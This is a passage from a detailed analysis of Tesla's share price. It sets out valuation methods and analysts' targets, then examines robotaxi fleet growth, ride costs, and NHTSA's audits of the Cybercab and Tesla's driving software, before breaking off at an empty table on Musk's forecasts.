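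The calculation works only if Tesla could one day stop spending the extra money and keep what it had bought. It could do that with a factory, at least for some years. It may not be able to with driving software, because competitors keep improving theirs and Tesla would fall behind if it stopped training new versions. Computing hardware also ages quickly. If Tesla has to spend $2.76 billion a quarter on research just to keep pace, then 2.6% is close to its true operating margin until the new businesses bring in revenue.

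Tesla's accounts record research that builds a new business and research that defends a position in the same line, so investors can't use them to tell which it is. Most of the spending so far also hasn't been charged against profit yet. Tesla charges research against profit in the quarter it does the work, but it spreads the cost of buildings and machines over the years it expects to use them, as depreciation. The value of its property, plant and equipment has risen from $40.6 billion to $50.6 billion since December. If the $20 billion of equipment that Tesla plans to buy this year lasted eight years on average, it would add about $0.6 billion of depreciation a quarter, nearly as much as the third quarter's operating income. Profit could therefore stay low for some time after spending peaks, even if the bulls are right.

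How long Tesla can wait for its AI spending to pay off depends on car sales, and sceptics also argue that these are at risk. KSL notes that rivals are launching newer and often cheaper models while Tesla relies on the ageing Model 3 and Model Y. Money spent on robots and data centres can't also go into new cars, and if the existing models sell less well, the cash for the AI businesses will shrink before they can support themselves. Tesla is still investing in batteries, which it says are limiting car production, and is expanding battery production in Berlin and Nevada. Musk hopes to build about 5 million cars a year by around 2030, well over twice the present rate.

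## How analysts turn future robotaxis into a share price today

Tesla's cars and batteries earn far too little to explain its share price, which closed at $386.47 on 21 October. An analyst who wants to justify that price has to estimate what profits from the 2030s are worth today. The main methods, which analysts often combine, are the price-earnings ratio, discounted cash flow, sum-of-the-parts valuation and weighting outcomes by probability.

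### The price-earnings ratio

The forward price-earnings ratio divides the share price by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. In late October, Jadeja put it at 159 for Tesla and 6 for General Motors, which means investors were paying $159 for each dollar of Tesla's expected annual profit.

At GM's ratio, Tesla's shares would have cost about $15, so investors are clearly paying for its AI businesses already. This makes it hard to accept one popular argument for the shares, that investors still price Tesla mainly as a carmaker. 金融界's *知名分析师Dan Ives看多特斯拉，目标价500美元，强调特斯拉本质是人工智能公司而非汽车制造商* (2026) attributes this view to Dan Ives, whom IT之家 identifies as an analyst at Yorkville Ives. Ives set a target of $500 on 10 October. He may still be right that the AI businesses are worth more than investors think.

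A high ratio can be reasonable if profit is about to grow quickly. Suppose a buyer at $386.47 wants the shares to gain 10% a year for ten years, and Tesla's ratio falls to 25 by then as its growth slows. The price must reach about $1,002, which requires a profit of about $40 a share. The current ratio of 159 implies expected profit of $2.43 a share, which would have to grow by about 32% a year for a decade.

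The price-to-earnings ratio also depends heavily on which profit figure the analyst uses. Wallace (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Upgraded at BNP Paribas Exane*, gives a ratio of 409 based on past profit, and a profit forecast of $0.71 a share for 2026. Ryder (2026), in *Tesla Stock Earnings Estimates Boosted by Erste Group Bank*, reports that Erste Group expects profit of $1.13 a share for 2027. In June, J.P. Morgan forecast about $1.95 a share for 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *JP Morgan upgrades Tesla to ‘neutral’, sees robotics driving long-term growth* (2026).

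| Profit per share | What it measures | Ratio at $386.47 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.71 | Forecast for 2026 (Wallace) | 544 |
| $0.91 | Past profit, implied by Wallace's ratio | 425 |
| $1.13 | Erste's forecast for 2027 | 342 |
| $1.95 | J.P. Morgan's June forecast for 2026 | 198 |
| $2.43 | Next year's profit, implied by Jadeja's ratio | 159 |

Most of the spread probably comes from stock-based pay. Tesla's adjusted profit, which excludes it, was $0.41 a share in the first quarter and $0.48 in the third. Those two quarters total $0.89, more than the lowest forecast of $0.71, so that forecast must follow standard accounting rules. The ratio of 159 almost certainly uses adjusted profit, which makes the shares look cheaper.

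### Discounted cash flow

A price-earnings ratio uses one year's profit, which is a poor guide to a business that has hardly started. A discounted cash flow calculation uses a forecast for every year. It reduces each year's cash according to how long investors must wait for it:

value today = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ + T/(1 + r)ⁿ

C is the cash left each year after the business pays its costs and buys its equipment. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors demand for waiting and taking the risk. T is the terminal value, the price at which the whole business could be sold in the final year, n. Analysts often estimate it as a multiple of that year's profit.

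The first few years account for much of a mature company's value. Tesla's free cash flow is still small, so nearly all of its value has to come from the later years and from T. Analysts therefore have to forecast far ahead. The Swiss bank UBS set its November target using a base case that extends to 2040, according to dpa-AFX's report of 24 November 2026, *UBS stuft Tesla auf 'Neutral'*.

The discount rate has a large effect on the value of earnings that far away. A payment of $100 due in 2040 is worth about $34 today at a rate of 8%, $26 at 10% and $20 at 12%. If two analysts forecast the same Tesla earnings for 2040, the one using 8% will value them about two thirds higher today than the one using 12%.

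Analysts often set the discount rate by starting with the return on a safe government bond and adding beta times the extra return that investors expect from shares in general. With an assumed safe return of 4% and an assumed extra return of 4.5%, the rate is 8.5% for an average share and 12.6% for Tesla, which has a beta of 1.92. An analyst who thinks this beta is too high, because it reflects traders' moods more than the risk to Tesla's profits, can defend a rate near 10%.

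### The sum of the parts

In a sum-of-the-parts valuation, an analyst values each business separately, adds the results and the company's cash, subtracts its debts and divides by the number of shares. The analyst might value the car business using a carmaker's price-earnings ratio and the robotaxi service using a discounted cash flow calculation. The breakdown shows clients which business the price target depends on.

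The main danger in valuing Tesla's businesses separately is double counting. An analyst who values the driving software as if every Tesla had a subscriber, and then values a robotaxi fleet made up of the same cars, counts some cars twice. The valuations also depend on one another because the car business pays for the AI businesses. An analyst who cuts the forecast for car sales therefore has to revise the robotaxi forecast too.

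ARK Invest, the fund manager whose long-term target made news on 27 October, has published how much of Tesla's value it expects to come from robotaxis. CleanTechnica's *Why ARK Invest Predicts Tesla Stock Will Hit $2,000 By 2027* (2023) reported that ARK expected robotaxis to supply 67% of Tesla's value in 2027. A year later, Fortune (2024) reported that ARK expected nearly 90% in 2029. *Tesla Rises 4% as ARK Reiterates $4,400 Long-Term Price Target* (Moadel, 2026) reports that ARK's current target is $4,400 a share by 2031, with robotaxis again accounting for most of the value.

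### Weighting outcomes by probability

Each method above values a single forecast. Since nobody knows whether the robotaxi service will succeed, an analyst can also value several outcomes and weight each by its probability.

ARK does this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input from a range the analyst has chosen. The computer calculates a share price from those values, then repeats the process with new ones. Tesla North's *ARK’s 2029 Expected Value for Tesla* (2024) counts 45 uncertain inputs in ARK's 2024 model. ARK Invest (2024) averaged one million simulations to reach an expected price of $2,600 in 2029. It estimated a 25% chance of a price of $2,000 or less and a 25% chance of $3,100 or more.

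Those probabilities are only as reliable as the input ranges behind them, and running a million simulations can't correct a range that is too narrow. Even in ARK's $2,000 "bear" case, Tesla collected $603 billion of ride-hailing revenue and sold 5.8 million cars. That is much less than ARK expected, but still far beyond anything Tesla has done. Sceptics mainly worry that there will be no large driverless service by 2029, and ARK gave very little weight to outcomes like that.

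Tesla's share price also gives an estimate of how far other investors disagree with ARK's current target. Discounted at 10% a year for five years, that target of $4,400 is worth about $2,730 today. Suppose Tesla's shares are worth $2,730 if ARK is right and $73 (explained below) if the AI businesses come to nothing. A price of $386.47 then implies a 12% chance that ARK is right. Investors also consider outcomes in between, so the probability they give ARK's full forecast is probably lower.

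The financial site 24/7 Wall St. also sets its bear case too high. Its target, which Jadeja explains, is $404.84, with a bull case of $466.97 and a bear case of $363.68. The bear case includes regulatory delays to the robotaxi service, rising costs and shrinking margins, yet it is only 6% below the market price, and Tesla's shares often move that far in a week.

The same target is partly circular, because a fifth of its starting value is just that day's closing share price. Half of the starting value comes from a forward price-earnings ratio, 30% from other analysts' targets, and 20% from a ratio based on past earnings. That last part came to exactly $386.47, the closing price, which is what an analyst gets by multiplying a company's earnings per share by its own current ratio.

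### Ratings and targets after 21 October

Six firms raised their price targets for Tesla on 22 October (EconoTimes, *Six Brokerages Raise Tesla Price Targets, Piper Sandler Leads at $475*). BNP Paribas Exane raised both its target and its rating the same day, according to Wallace. Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) repeated its "outperform" rating, which is close to a recommendation to buy, with a target of $480 (Lincoln, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Stock Rating Reaffirmed as Outperform by Royal Bank Of Canada*). Jefferies rated Tesla "hold" and left its target unchanged (dpa-AFX, 2026, *JEFFERIES stuft Tesla auf 'Hold'*). "Hold", "neutral" and "equal weight" all mean roughly that the analyst sees no strong reason to buy or sell.

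| Firm | Rating | Old target | New target | New target above $386.47 by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBC | outperform | – | $480 | 24% |
| Piper Sandler | – | $450 | $475 | 23% |
| Mizuho | outperform (early 2026) | $450 | $460 | 19% |
| Canaccord Genuity | – | $410 | $442 | 14% |
| J.P. Morgan | neutral | $415 | $430 | 11% |
| UBS | neutral | $391 | $425 | 10% |
| BNP Paribas Exane | neutral, up from underperform | $266 | $420 | 9% |
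| Morgan Stanley | equal weight (early 2026) | $400 | $410 | 6% |
| Jefferies | hold | $400 | $400 | 4% |

Newsquawk's *Sell-side on Tesla (TSLA)* is the source for the two ratings from early 2026. It also lists Goldman Sachs at neutral with a target of $405 and Barclays at equal weight with a target of $360. Barclays upgraded Tesla on 26 October, and UBS raised its target again, to $430, on 24 November.

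A neutral analyst can set a price target 10% above the current price and still think the shares are fairly priced. The target is for a date about a year away, and investors want a return for waiting. An analyst who thinks $386.47 is the right price today, and that shareholders should earn 10% a year, would set a target of $425, which matches UBS's target to the dollar.

No firm in the table lowered its target after a quarter in which net profit fell by 43%. Their valuations depend mostly on profits many years away, which one weak quarter does little to predict. A month before the results, 金融界's *瑞银：维持特斯拉 (TSLA.US)“中性” 评级 目标价 385 美元 AI 叙事主导股价定价逻辑* (2026) reported UBS's view that the AI story had replaced car deliveries as the main driver of the share price. Early in the year, Goldman Sachs similarly tied a large part of Tesla's implied value to future AI profits. EconoTimes does not split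 the six targets it lists between cars and AI, but if today's business is worth $73 a share, the AI businesses make up 82% to 85% of each target in the table.

The table leaves out the most extreme price targets because they date from earlier in October. HSBC repeated its target of $157 on 5 October, and Tigress Financial repeated its target of $550 on 8 October. Wallace counts 25 analysts with a buy or strong buy rating, 20 with a hold and three with a sell. He gives an average target of $408.61.

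Analysts were much more doubtful a year earlier. TipRanks' *Wall Street Analysts Split on Tesla Stock (TSLA) After Q3 Miss* counted ten sell ratings out of 38 in October 2025 and gave an average target of $363.50, about 17% below the share price. Since then the price has fallen roughly 12% and the average target has risen about the same percentage. The two averages come from different websites and cover different analysts, but the average target is clearly no longer below the share price.

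Targets also tend to follow the share price. UBS lowered its target from $442 to $385 after the July results, according to dpa-AFX's July report on UBS, when the shares had just crashed. On 22 October it first left its target at $391, as dpa-AFX reported that day, and then raised it to $425. J.P. Morgan lowered its target from $445 to $415 in late September (Garza, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Cuts Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Price Target to $415.00*) and raised it again within a month. The same news can move both the price and the targets, so this pattern doesn't prove that analysts copy the market, but it is a reason not to treat a rising average target as independent evidence that the shares are worth more.

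### Working backwards from the price

An investor who distrusts these forecasts can start from the share price instead and calculate what Tesla would have to earn to justify it. The inputs below are round numbers, except the share price, the ratio of 159 and the number of shares.

1. Divide $386.47 by 159. The expected profit is $2.43 a share.
2. Multiply that by 30, a generous ratio for a carmaker and five times GM's. Today's business is worth about $73 a share.
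3. Subtract $73 from the price. About $313 a share, or 81% of the price, is for businesses that barely exist yet.
4. Multiply by 3.58 billion shares, the number implied by Tesla's net profit and its profit per share. These businesses are valued at about $1.12 trillion.
5. Let that value grow by 10% a year for ten years, the return that investors want. It must reach about $2.91 trillion in 2036.
6. Divide by 25, an assumed price-earnings ratio for 2036. The new businesses must earn about $116 billion a year.
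7. Divide by $15,000, an assumed yearly profit per robotaxi. Tesla would need about 7.8 million of them if they alone supplied the profit.

Tesla's net profit in the third quarter was $787 million, or about $3.1 billion at an annual rate. The new businesses would have to earn 37 times as much. A yearly profit of $15,000 per car is about $41 a day after electricity, cleaning, repairs, insurance, tax and the cost of the car.

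Published forecasts can replace some of the assumed numbers. J.P. Morgan's analysts expected profit of about $7.50 a share by 2030, nearly four times their forecast for 2026. If they are right, a buyer at $386.47 who wants 10% a year would have to sell in late 2030 at 75 times that year's profit. So even that growth doesn't justify the price unless investors in 2030 expect much more. Profit would have to grow 32% a year from 2030 to 2036 to reach the $144 billion that the whole company would need to earn in 2036 under the assumptions above.

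In its 2024 bear case, ARK assumed that Tesla would keep 32% of its revenue as profit before interest, tax and depreciation. At that margin, $116 billion of profit requires at least $364 billion of revenue, which is more than three times Tesla's current total revenue but well below the $603 billion of ride-hailing revenue in the same bear case. The market price therefore requires a very large new business, though a smaller and later one than ARK forecasts.

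### How well the example holds up

Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Change to the example | Annual profit needed in 2036 | Robotaxis needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $116 billion | 7.8 million |
| Today's business valued at 6 times profit, like GM | $138 billion | 9.2 million |
| Today's business valued at 50 times profit | $98 billion | 6.6 million |
| Investors want 8% a year | $97 billion | 6.5 million |
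| Investors want 12% a year | $139 billion | 9.3 million |
| Ratio of 20 in 2036 | $146 billion | 9.7 million |
| Ratio of 30 in 2036 | $97 billion | 6.5 million |
| 3.95 billion shares | $128 billion | 8.6 million |
| Profit of $10,000 per car | $116 billion | 11.6 million |
| Profit of $20,000 per car | $116 billion | 5.8 million |

The row with 3.95 billion shares uses the count implied by the $1.47 trillion market value that Wallace gives. The larger count probably includes shares that Tesla has issued as pay but that the recipients have not yet earned. If they earn them, future profits will be divided among more shares.

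Bulls can fairly object that the second step undervalues today's business, because it counts spending on AI research for the new businesses against current profit. Tesla spent $1.13 billion more on research in the third quarter than a year before, or about $4.5 billion more at an annual rate. Adding back the full increase, without subtracting tax, raises profit by $1.26 a share and the value of today's business to about $111 a share. The profit needed in 2036 then falls to $102 billion, and the number of robotaxis needed falls to 6.8 million.

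Sceptics can make an almost equal correction in the other direction. The $2.43 a share leaves out stock-based pay, which cost Tesla $1.17 billion in the quarter. Subtracting a year of that pay, about $1.31 a share, leaves $1.12, very close to Erste's forecast. Today's business is then worth only $34 a share, and the new ones must earn $131 billion. The two corrections overlap a little because some of the stock goes to researchers, but applying both barely changes the original answer.

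The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that robotaxis supply all the profit. If driving software and humanoid robots supplied half of it, Tesla would need 3.9 million robotaxis, though the required $116 billion would stay the same. The example also ignores Tesla's $45.4 billion of cash and short-term investments, which support a small part of the share price, about $13 a share.

The cost of the fleet is a much larger factor, and it counts against Tesla. The fifth step assumes that the new businesses grow without any more money from shareholders. But Tesla plans to keep most of its Cybercabs, and 7.8 million of them at $30,000 each would cost about $230 billion. That price is the most that Musk once suggested a private buyer would pay. Tesla could build the cars for less, and earnings from early cars could pay for later ones. But if Tesla had to sell new shares to finance the fleet,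 today's shareholders would own a smaller part of the company, and it would need a larger total profit for them to earn their 10%.

### What a delay costs

Discounting also lowers the value of a business that arrives late. If its profits are as large as planned but come d years later, its value today falls by a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵈ, where r is the discount rate. At a rate of 10%, a one-year delay reduces the value by 9%, a two-year delay by 17% and a five-year delay by 38%.

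In the example, a two-year delay would take $54 off the $313 and lower the share price to about $332, a fall of 14%. That is more than twice the fall in 24/7 Wall St.'s bear case. Two more years of the extra research spending would cost much less, about $9 billion, or $2.50 a share.

The same arithmetic suggests how investors may have interpreted the lower spending forecast in October. Tesla's shares were down about $12 early in the afternoon of 22 October. A delay of about five months to all the new businesses would be enough to justify that fall. The decline in the wider market probably explains most of it, so investors may have expected a shorter delay or none. The calculation still shows why a delay that makes little difference to the factory can affect the share price.

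The formula assumes that a delay only postpones the profits. If a competitor wins the passengers first, or fares fall before Tesla's fleet is large, some of the profits will never arrive. A delay can also lower investors' estimate of the probability of success, which reduces the share price more than the wait itself. In the 12% example above, lowering that probability by one percentage point takes about $27 off the share price, as much as a delay of almost a year.

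ARK Invest's price targets for Tesla show how a higher target can hide a delay. ARK once expected the shares to reach $1,500 by 2026, according to CleanTechnica. The highest price in the year to October was $498.83, and investors who bought because of that target now hold shares worth about a quarter of it. ARK's next target was $2,000 by 2027, which it changed in 2024 to $2,600 by 2029. A shareholder who wants to earn 10% a year would need $2,420 in 2029 to make up for not getting $2,000 in 2027, so most of the increase was compensation for the delay. ARK's target of $4,400 by 2031 is a real increase, even after allowing for the extra two years.

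### How careful analysts reach opposite ratings

Suppose two analysts agree that Tesla's new businesses will earn $116 billion in 2036 and that today's business is worth $73 a share. Analyst A thinks investors should demand a return of 9% a year and will pay 28 times profit in 2036. Analyst B thinks they should demand 11% and will pay 22 times profit. All four numbers are close to the ones in the example, and each analyst could defend their own two to a client.

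| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of the new businesses in 2036 | $116 billion | $116 billion |
| Discount rate | 9% | 11% |
| Price-earnings ratio in 2036 | 28 | 22 |
| New businesses, per share today | $385 | $252 |
| Today's business, per share | $73 | $73 |
| Value of a share | $458 | $325 |
| Compared with $386.47 | 18% higher | 16% lower |

A would tell clients to buy and B would tell them to sell, although they agree about robotaxis. If A also expected 10% more profit than in the example and B 10% less, their values would be $496 and $300. That range is wider than the one in the table of October targets, yet A and B would still agree on whether the technology works.

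HSBC's $157 price target and Tigress's $550 target are too far apart for discount rates alone to explain the gap easily, so the firms probably disagree about the technology or about how much of the profit Tesla would keep. An investor can't tell which from the targets. The assumptions in an analyst's report are more useful than the target, because Tesla's later results can prove some of them wrong.

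J.P. Morgan's price target for Tesla shows how much a valuation depends on the analyst who chooses the assumptions. Rajat Gupta took over the bank's coverage of Tesla in May 2026. On 5 June, according to BNN Bloomberg, the bank raised its target from $145 to $475. Tesla had changed far less than that in a month, but the bank's new analyst was willing to count profits beyond 2028 in the valuation.

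## Whether the robotaxi service can grow as fast as the price assumes

By early December 2026, just over 1,000 Cybercabs were on the Texas vehicle register. The worked example for Tesla's share price requires about 7.8 million robotaxis in 2036, so a fleet of 1,000 would have to grow by about 145% a year for ten years. Bulls think Tesla can manage this because its car is cheap to build and its software should work in any city. Sceptics reply that the car makes up only a small part of the cost of a ride, and that Tesla may not be legally allowed to put the Cybercab on the road.

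### Cities, cars and miles

Tesla's Robotaxi service began as a small pilot in Austin in June 2025. By 19 November 2026 it also served Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. All eight cities are in Texas or Florida, which have fewer regulatory obstacles than other states. Tesla also carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but a driver supervises each car there because of California's rules.

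Only Austin and Dallas had Cybercabs in November. The other cities had Model Ys, and some of Tesla's Model Ys still carried a human safety monitor in October, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026), a Reuters report. Counting cities therefore overstates how much of the service is driverless.

The Austin service area grew from about 272 square miles early in the year to 443 in November and 689 in early December, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), which adds that enthusiasts could not get a ride in every part of the new area. Tesla said in October that more than 300 Cybercabs were operating in Austin. The number on the Texas register rose from 45 on the eve of the September launch to 1,000, but a registered car may be parked or still in testing.

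Miles are a better measure of activity, though Tesla has changed what it counts. The July totals below come from *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), another Reuters report. The September total comes from *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026), and the December total comes from *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari).

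| Date | Tesla's total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2026 | 2.5 million miles | all travel by paying customers |
| 22 July 2026 | 380,000 miles | the part of that with no monitor in the car |
| 3 September 2026 | 1 million miles | unsupervised driving |
| 2 December 2026 | 10 million miles | "autonomous" driving, which Tesla did not define |

Kothari could not tell whether the 10 million miles include supervised trips, but Tesla's daily mileage suggests that they mostly don't. The fleet was covering about 230,400 miles a day in early December, nearly three times its rate six weeks earlier. If the rate rose steadily, the cars drove about 6.3 million miles in those six weeks and had driven about 3.7 million by mid-October.

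If the count included supervised trips, it would have passed 3.1 million miles by 3 September. That would leave only 0.6 million miles for the next six weeks, or about 13,000 a day, but the fleet was driving about 77,000 a day by the end of that period. Counting only unsupervised miles leaves 2.7 million, or 60,000 a day, which fits that rate much better. This is a rough check, but if it is right, Tesla's driverless mileage grew about tenfold in three months.

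### The gap with Waymo

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, leads the United States in both paid driverless rides and cities served. It had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026. That is nearly 580 times the unsupervised miles Tesla had driven by July, and 22 times the 10 million it had driven by December. The gap is wider than these ratios suggest, because they leave out the miles Waymo has driven since March.

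At its early December pace, Tesla would need about two and a half years to reach the total Waymo had in March, but only about four months if its daily mileage kept tripling every six weeks. Three months of data is too little to tell whether bulls, who can point to the tripling, or sceptics, who can point to the small starting fleet, are right. Such growth is easiest when a company is putting its first thousand cars into cities it has already mapped, and it can't last, because a year of it would multiply the mileage thousands of times over.

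Bulls have always argued that Tesla could expand its robotaxi service quickly. Before the Austin launch, Musk called Tesla's technology "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's city-by-city approach. Barclays analysts wrote in July that investors saw the ability to scale faster as Tesla's advantage, but that many had found the expansion "somewhat 'slow'". The autumn figures are the first good evidence for the bulls' argument, although Tesla is still adding one city at a time, as Waymo did.

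The federal regulator's file dates the Cybercab's commercial service in Austin from 3 September. Dallas was therefore the second city, although 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla Cybercab Launch in Dallas Looks Days Away as 50+ Units Arrive* (2026) implied in mid-November that the car was about to carry paying riders for the first time.

### What a ride costs Tesla

Tesla's cars steer by cameras, while Waymo's also carry radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. The extra equipment raises the price of each car. Tesla designed the Cybercab with two seats and no manual controls, partly to make it cheap, and now sells it for $29,990. Bulls conclude that Tesla can charge less per mile than any competitor and still make a profit.

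Sceptics answer that a robotaxi company has many costs besides the car. It must pay for insurance, cleaning, charging, parking and remote staff to help when a car gets stuck, and for the hours when a car has no passenger. Tesla does not publish these costs, so the table below uses made-up but plausible figures to show which matter most.

The starting case is a $30,000 car that lasts five years and works 16 hours a day. Insurance costs $20 a day, and cleaning and parking cost another $15. Electricity, tyres and repairs cost 8 cents a mile. One remote worker, paid $30 an hour, looks after 50 cars. Each car drives 200 miles a day, 120 of them with a paying passenger.

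| Change to the starting case | Cost per paid mile |
|---|---|
| None | $0.64 |
| Insurance costs twice as much | $0.81 |
| The car costs $90,000 | $0.92 |
| One remote worker for every 10 cars | $0.96 |
| The car drives 100 miles a day, 50 of them paid | $1.38 |
| A paid monitor sits in every car | $4.64 |

Tripling the car's price adds about 27 cents a mile to the cost. Halving the distance it drives, with a slightly smaller share of those miles paid, adds 74 cents. In this example, the cheap car loses its whole advantage over a busy $90,000 competitor if it carries passengers for about 78 miles a day instead of 120. The price of the car matters, as the bulls say, but a company with more customers could make up for a more expensive car by keeping it busy.

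With a human monitor in each car, the service costs more to run than an ordinary taxi service that pays its drivers the same wage, because Tesla also has to pay remote staff.

The price-based example assumed a yearly profit of $15,000 per robotaxi, or about $41 a day. To earn that in the starting case, Tesla would have to charge about 98 cents a paid mile, before tax. A taxi with a driver usually costs far more in an American city, so the assumed profit is not absurd. With the quiet car, the fare would have to be about $2.20 a paid mile, which would remove much of the price advantage over a taxi with a driver.

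Tesla's real fleet might be closer to either case. If 1,000 cars drove the 230,400 miles a day, each averaged about 230 miles, more than in the starting case. But the total includes an unknown number of Model Ys, so the fleet may have been larger. With 2,000 cars, the average would be about 115 miles. Tesla has not said how many of those miles were driven without passengers.

### The rules for a car without a steering wheel

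The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards for American cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and the agency checks afterwards. In most other countries, a company needs approval before it launches a new model. Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab meets all the standards that apply to it, but there is a dispute about which standards apply.

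The standard for brakes, for example, requires a foot control, and the Cybercab has no pedals. Other standards cover mirrors and turn signals that cancel when the driver turns the wheel back. A company that wants to build a car without these parts can ask NHTSA for an exemption, wait for new rules, or argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a car that never has a driver. Tesla seems to have chosen the last option.

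An exemption would have been legally safer, but Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains that it limits production. The limit has long been 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. That would be enough for two or three cities but far too little for a company whose chief executive talks of two million Cybercabs in the United States.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tried Tesla's approach first. In July 2022 it certified that its own car without a steering wheel met federal safety standards, and NHTSA began investigating the following March, according to Gear Live (2026). Zoox later sought an exemption and agreed to stop saying that the car met the standards, a process that lasted into 2025. NHTSA approved a petition from Zoox in July 2026 (Stan, 2026), four years after the first certification.

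Tesla may not have to wait as long, because NHTSA says it has begun work on eight new rules and hopes to finish them in the coming months. They cover brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors, among other things. The existing standards remain in force until then. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, supports automated vehicles but says NHTSA must make sure companies follow the law as it stands.

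### The federal audit of the Cybercab

NHTSA opened investigation AQ26002 on 3 September, the day the Cybercab began paid service. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the opening document, estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 cars. The agency is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification that the car meets federal safety standards, not testing how well the software drives. The review includes how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply.

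The investigation is an "audit query", which means NHTSA is collecting information and has not yet decided whether anyone broke a rule. On 10 September the agency sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. In one of them, the agency asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls in order to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October.

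Tesla replied but marked its entire answer confidential, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Investors therefore can't judge the legal case on which the Cybercab depends. The secrecy is not evidence that the case is weak, because companies often keep technical data from competitors.

The audit does not stop Tesla from running or selling the Cybercab, and Tesla started the Dallas service while the audit was open. A finding by NHTSA that the car failed a federal standard would have much greater consequences, because federal law forbids companies to sell new cars that fail one or to introduce them on the market. NHTSA could also order a recall, and adding a brake pedal to a Cybercab would be difficult.

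*NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) puts the money at stake at $139 million, about 0.3% of Tesla's cash and short-term investments. A delay would cost shareholders far more, because at a 10% discount rate, losing a year takes about 9% off the value of the new businesses. Tesla could keep running its Model Ys, which have steering wheels, but the version it plans without one would raise the same legal questions.

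An outright ban looks unlikely because the government is trying to remove the rules in question. A limit on numbers until the new rules are final seems more plausible, and it would hurt Tesla most if its factory were ready before the rules were. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said on the October call that he thought manufacturing would be the easy part and that the company's main concern was getting approvals to deploy Cybercabs as fast as it could build them.

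In mid-November, 24/7 Wall St. repeated a social media post saying that Tesla had regulatory approval to offer the Cybercab nationwide. The claim warrants caution because, according to Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, NHTSA does not normally approve new models and was still investigating on 3 December.

### Other investigations and the crash figures

NHTSA has several other open or recent files on Tesla's driving software, and news reports sometimes run them together with the Cybercab audit.

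| File | Subject | Stage in the latest document |
|---|---|---|
| AQ26002 | Whether the Cybercab meets federal standards | Audit query, opened September 2026 |
| DP26010 | Robotaxis speeding in school zones | Petition under review, opened October 2026 |
| EA26002 | FSD when visibility is poor | Engineering analysis, since July 2026 |
| PE25012 | FSD breaking traffic laws | Preliminary evaluation, December 2025 |
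| AQ25002 | Tesla's late crash reports | Audit query, October 2025 |

The visibility case is the most advanced. NHTSA has upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency decides whether to seek a recall, according to its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency is asking whether FSD detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of Tesla's answers to 23 September.

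That case concerns cars with a driver, but it is also relevant to the bulls' cost argument. Sun glare, fog and dust can blind a camera, while radar and lidar can often still detect an obstacle. If NHTSA decided that cameras alone were not enough, Tesla would have to add sensors, change the software or keep cars off the road in bad conditions, any of which would reduce the savings.

By December 2025, the traffic-law case rested on 62 complaints and 14 crash reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). These came from ordinary owners' cars and don't include mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. The school-zone petition came with three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports about an estimated 1,000 robotaxis, with no crashes or injuries.

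In July, Elluswamy said the driverless service had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). This is Tesla's main safety claim for the service, but it is hard to check without a definition of "notable". The distance is also too short to show that the service is safer than an average driver. American drivers have a police-recorded crash roughly once every 500,000 miles, so an average driver would have a nearly even chance of covering 380,000 miles without one.

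Ten million miles would be enough for a rough estimate of the ordinary crash rate, because an average driver would have about 20 crashes in that distance, but Tesla gave no crash count with the December milestone. Deaths are much rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles, so even 10 million miles without one would be almost no evidence about the death rate. Waymo's 220 million miles allow a much better comparison with human drivers.

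Tesla's public crash reports may also be incomplete for recent months. Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving soon after they happen, but NHTSA said in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crash.

In November Tesla advertised FSD on a billboard in Times Square as seven times safer than a human, citing more than 15 billion miles. Almost all of those miles were supervised, and the safety record improves when a person takes over just before a collision, which nobody is there to do in a robotaxi.

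Single crashes can mislead in the other direction. In October, a Cybercab lost a door panel in a crash in Philadelphia, where Tesla has no permit to run robotaxis. *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* (Lambert, 2026) notes that nobody knew who was at fault, so investors can learn very little about the software from it.

### Musk's forecasts since 2019

Because so little of the expected fleet exists, investors have to decide how much to trust Musk's predictions, which he has been making for more than seven years. Insurance Journal (2025) reported his April 2025 forecast, and BNN Bloomberg reported the one from July 2025.

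| Date | Musk's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
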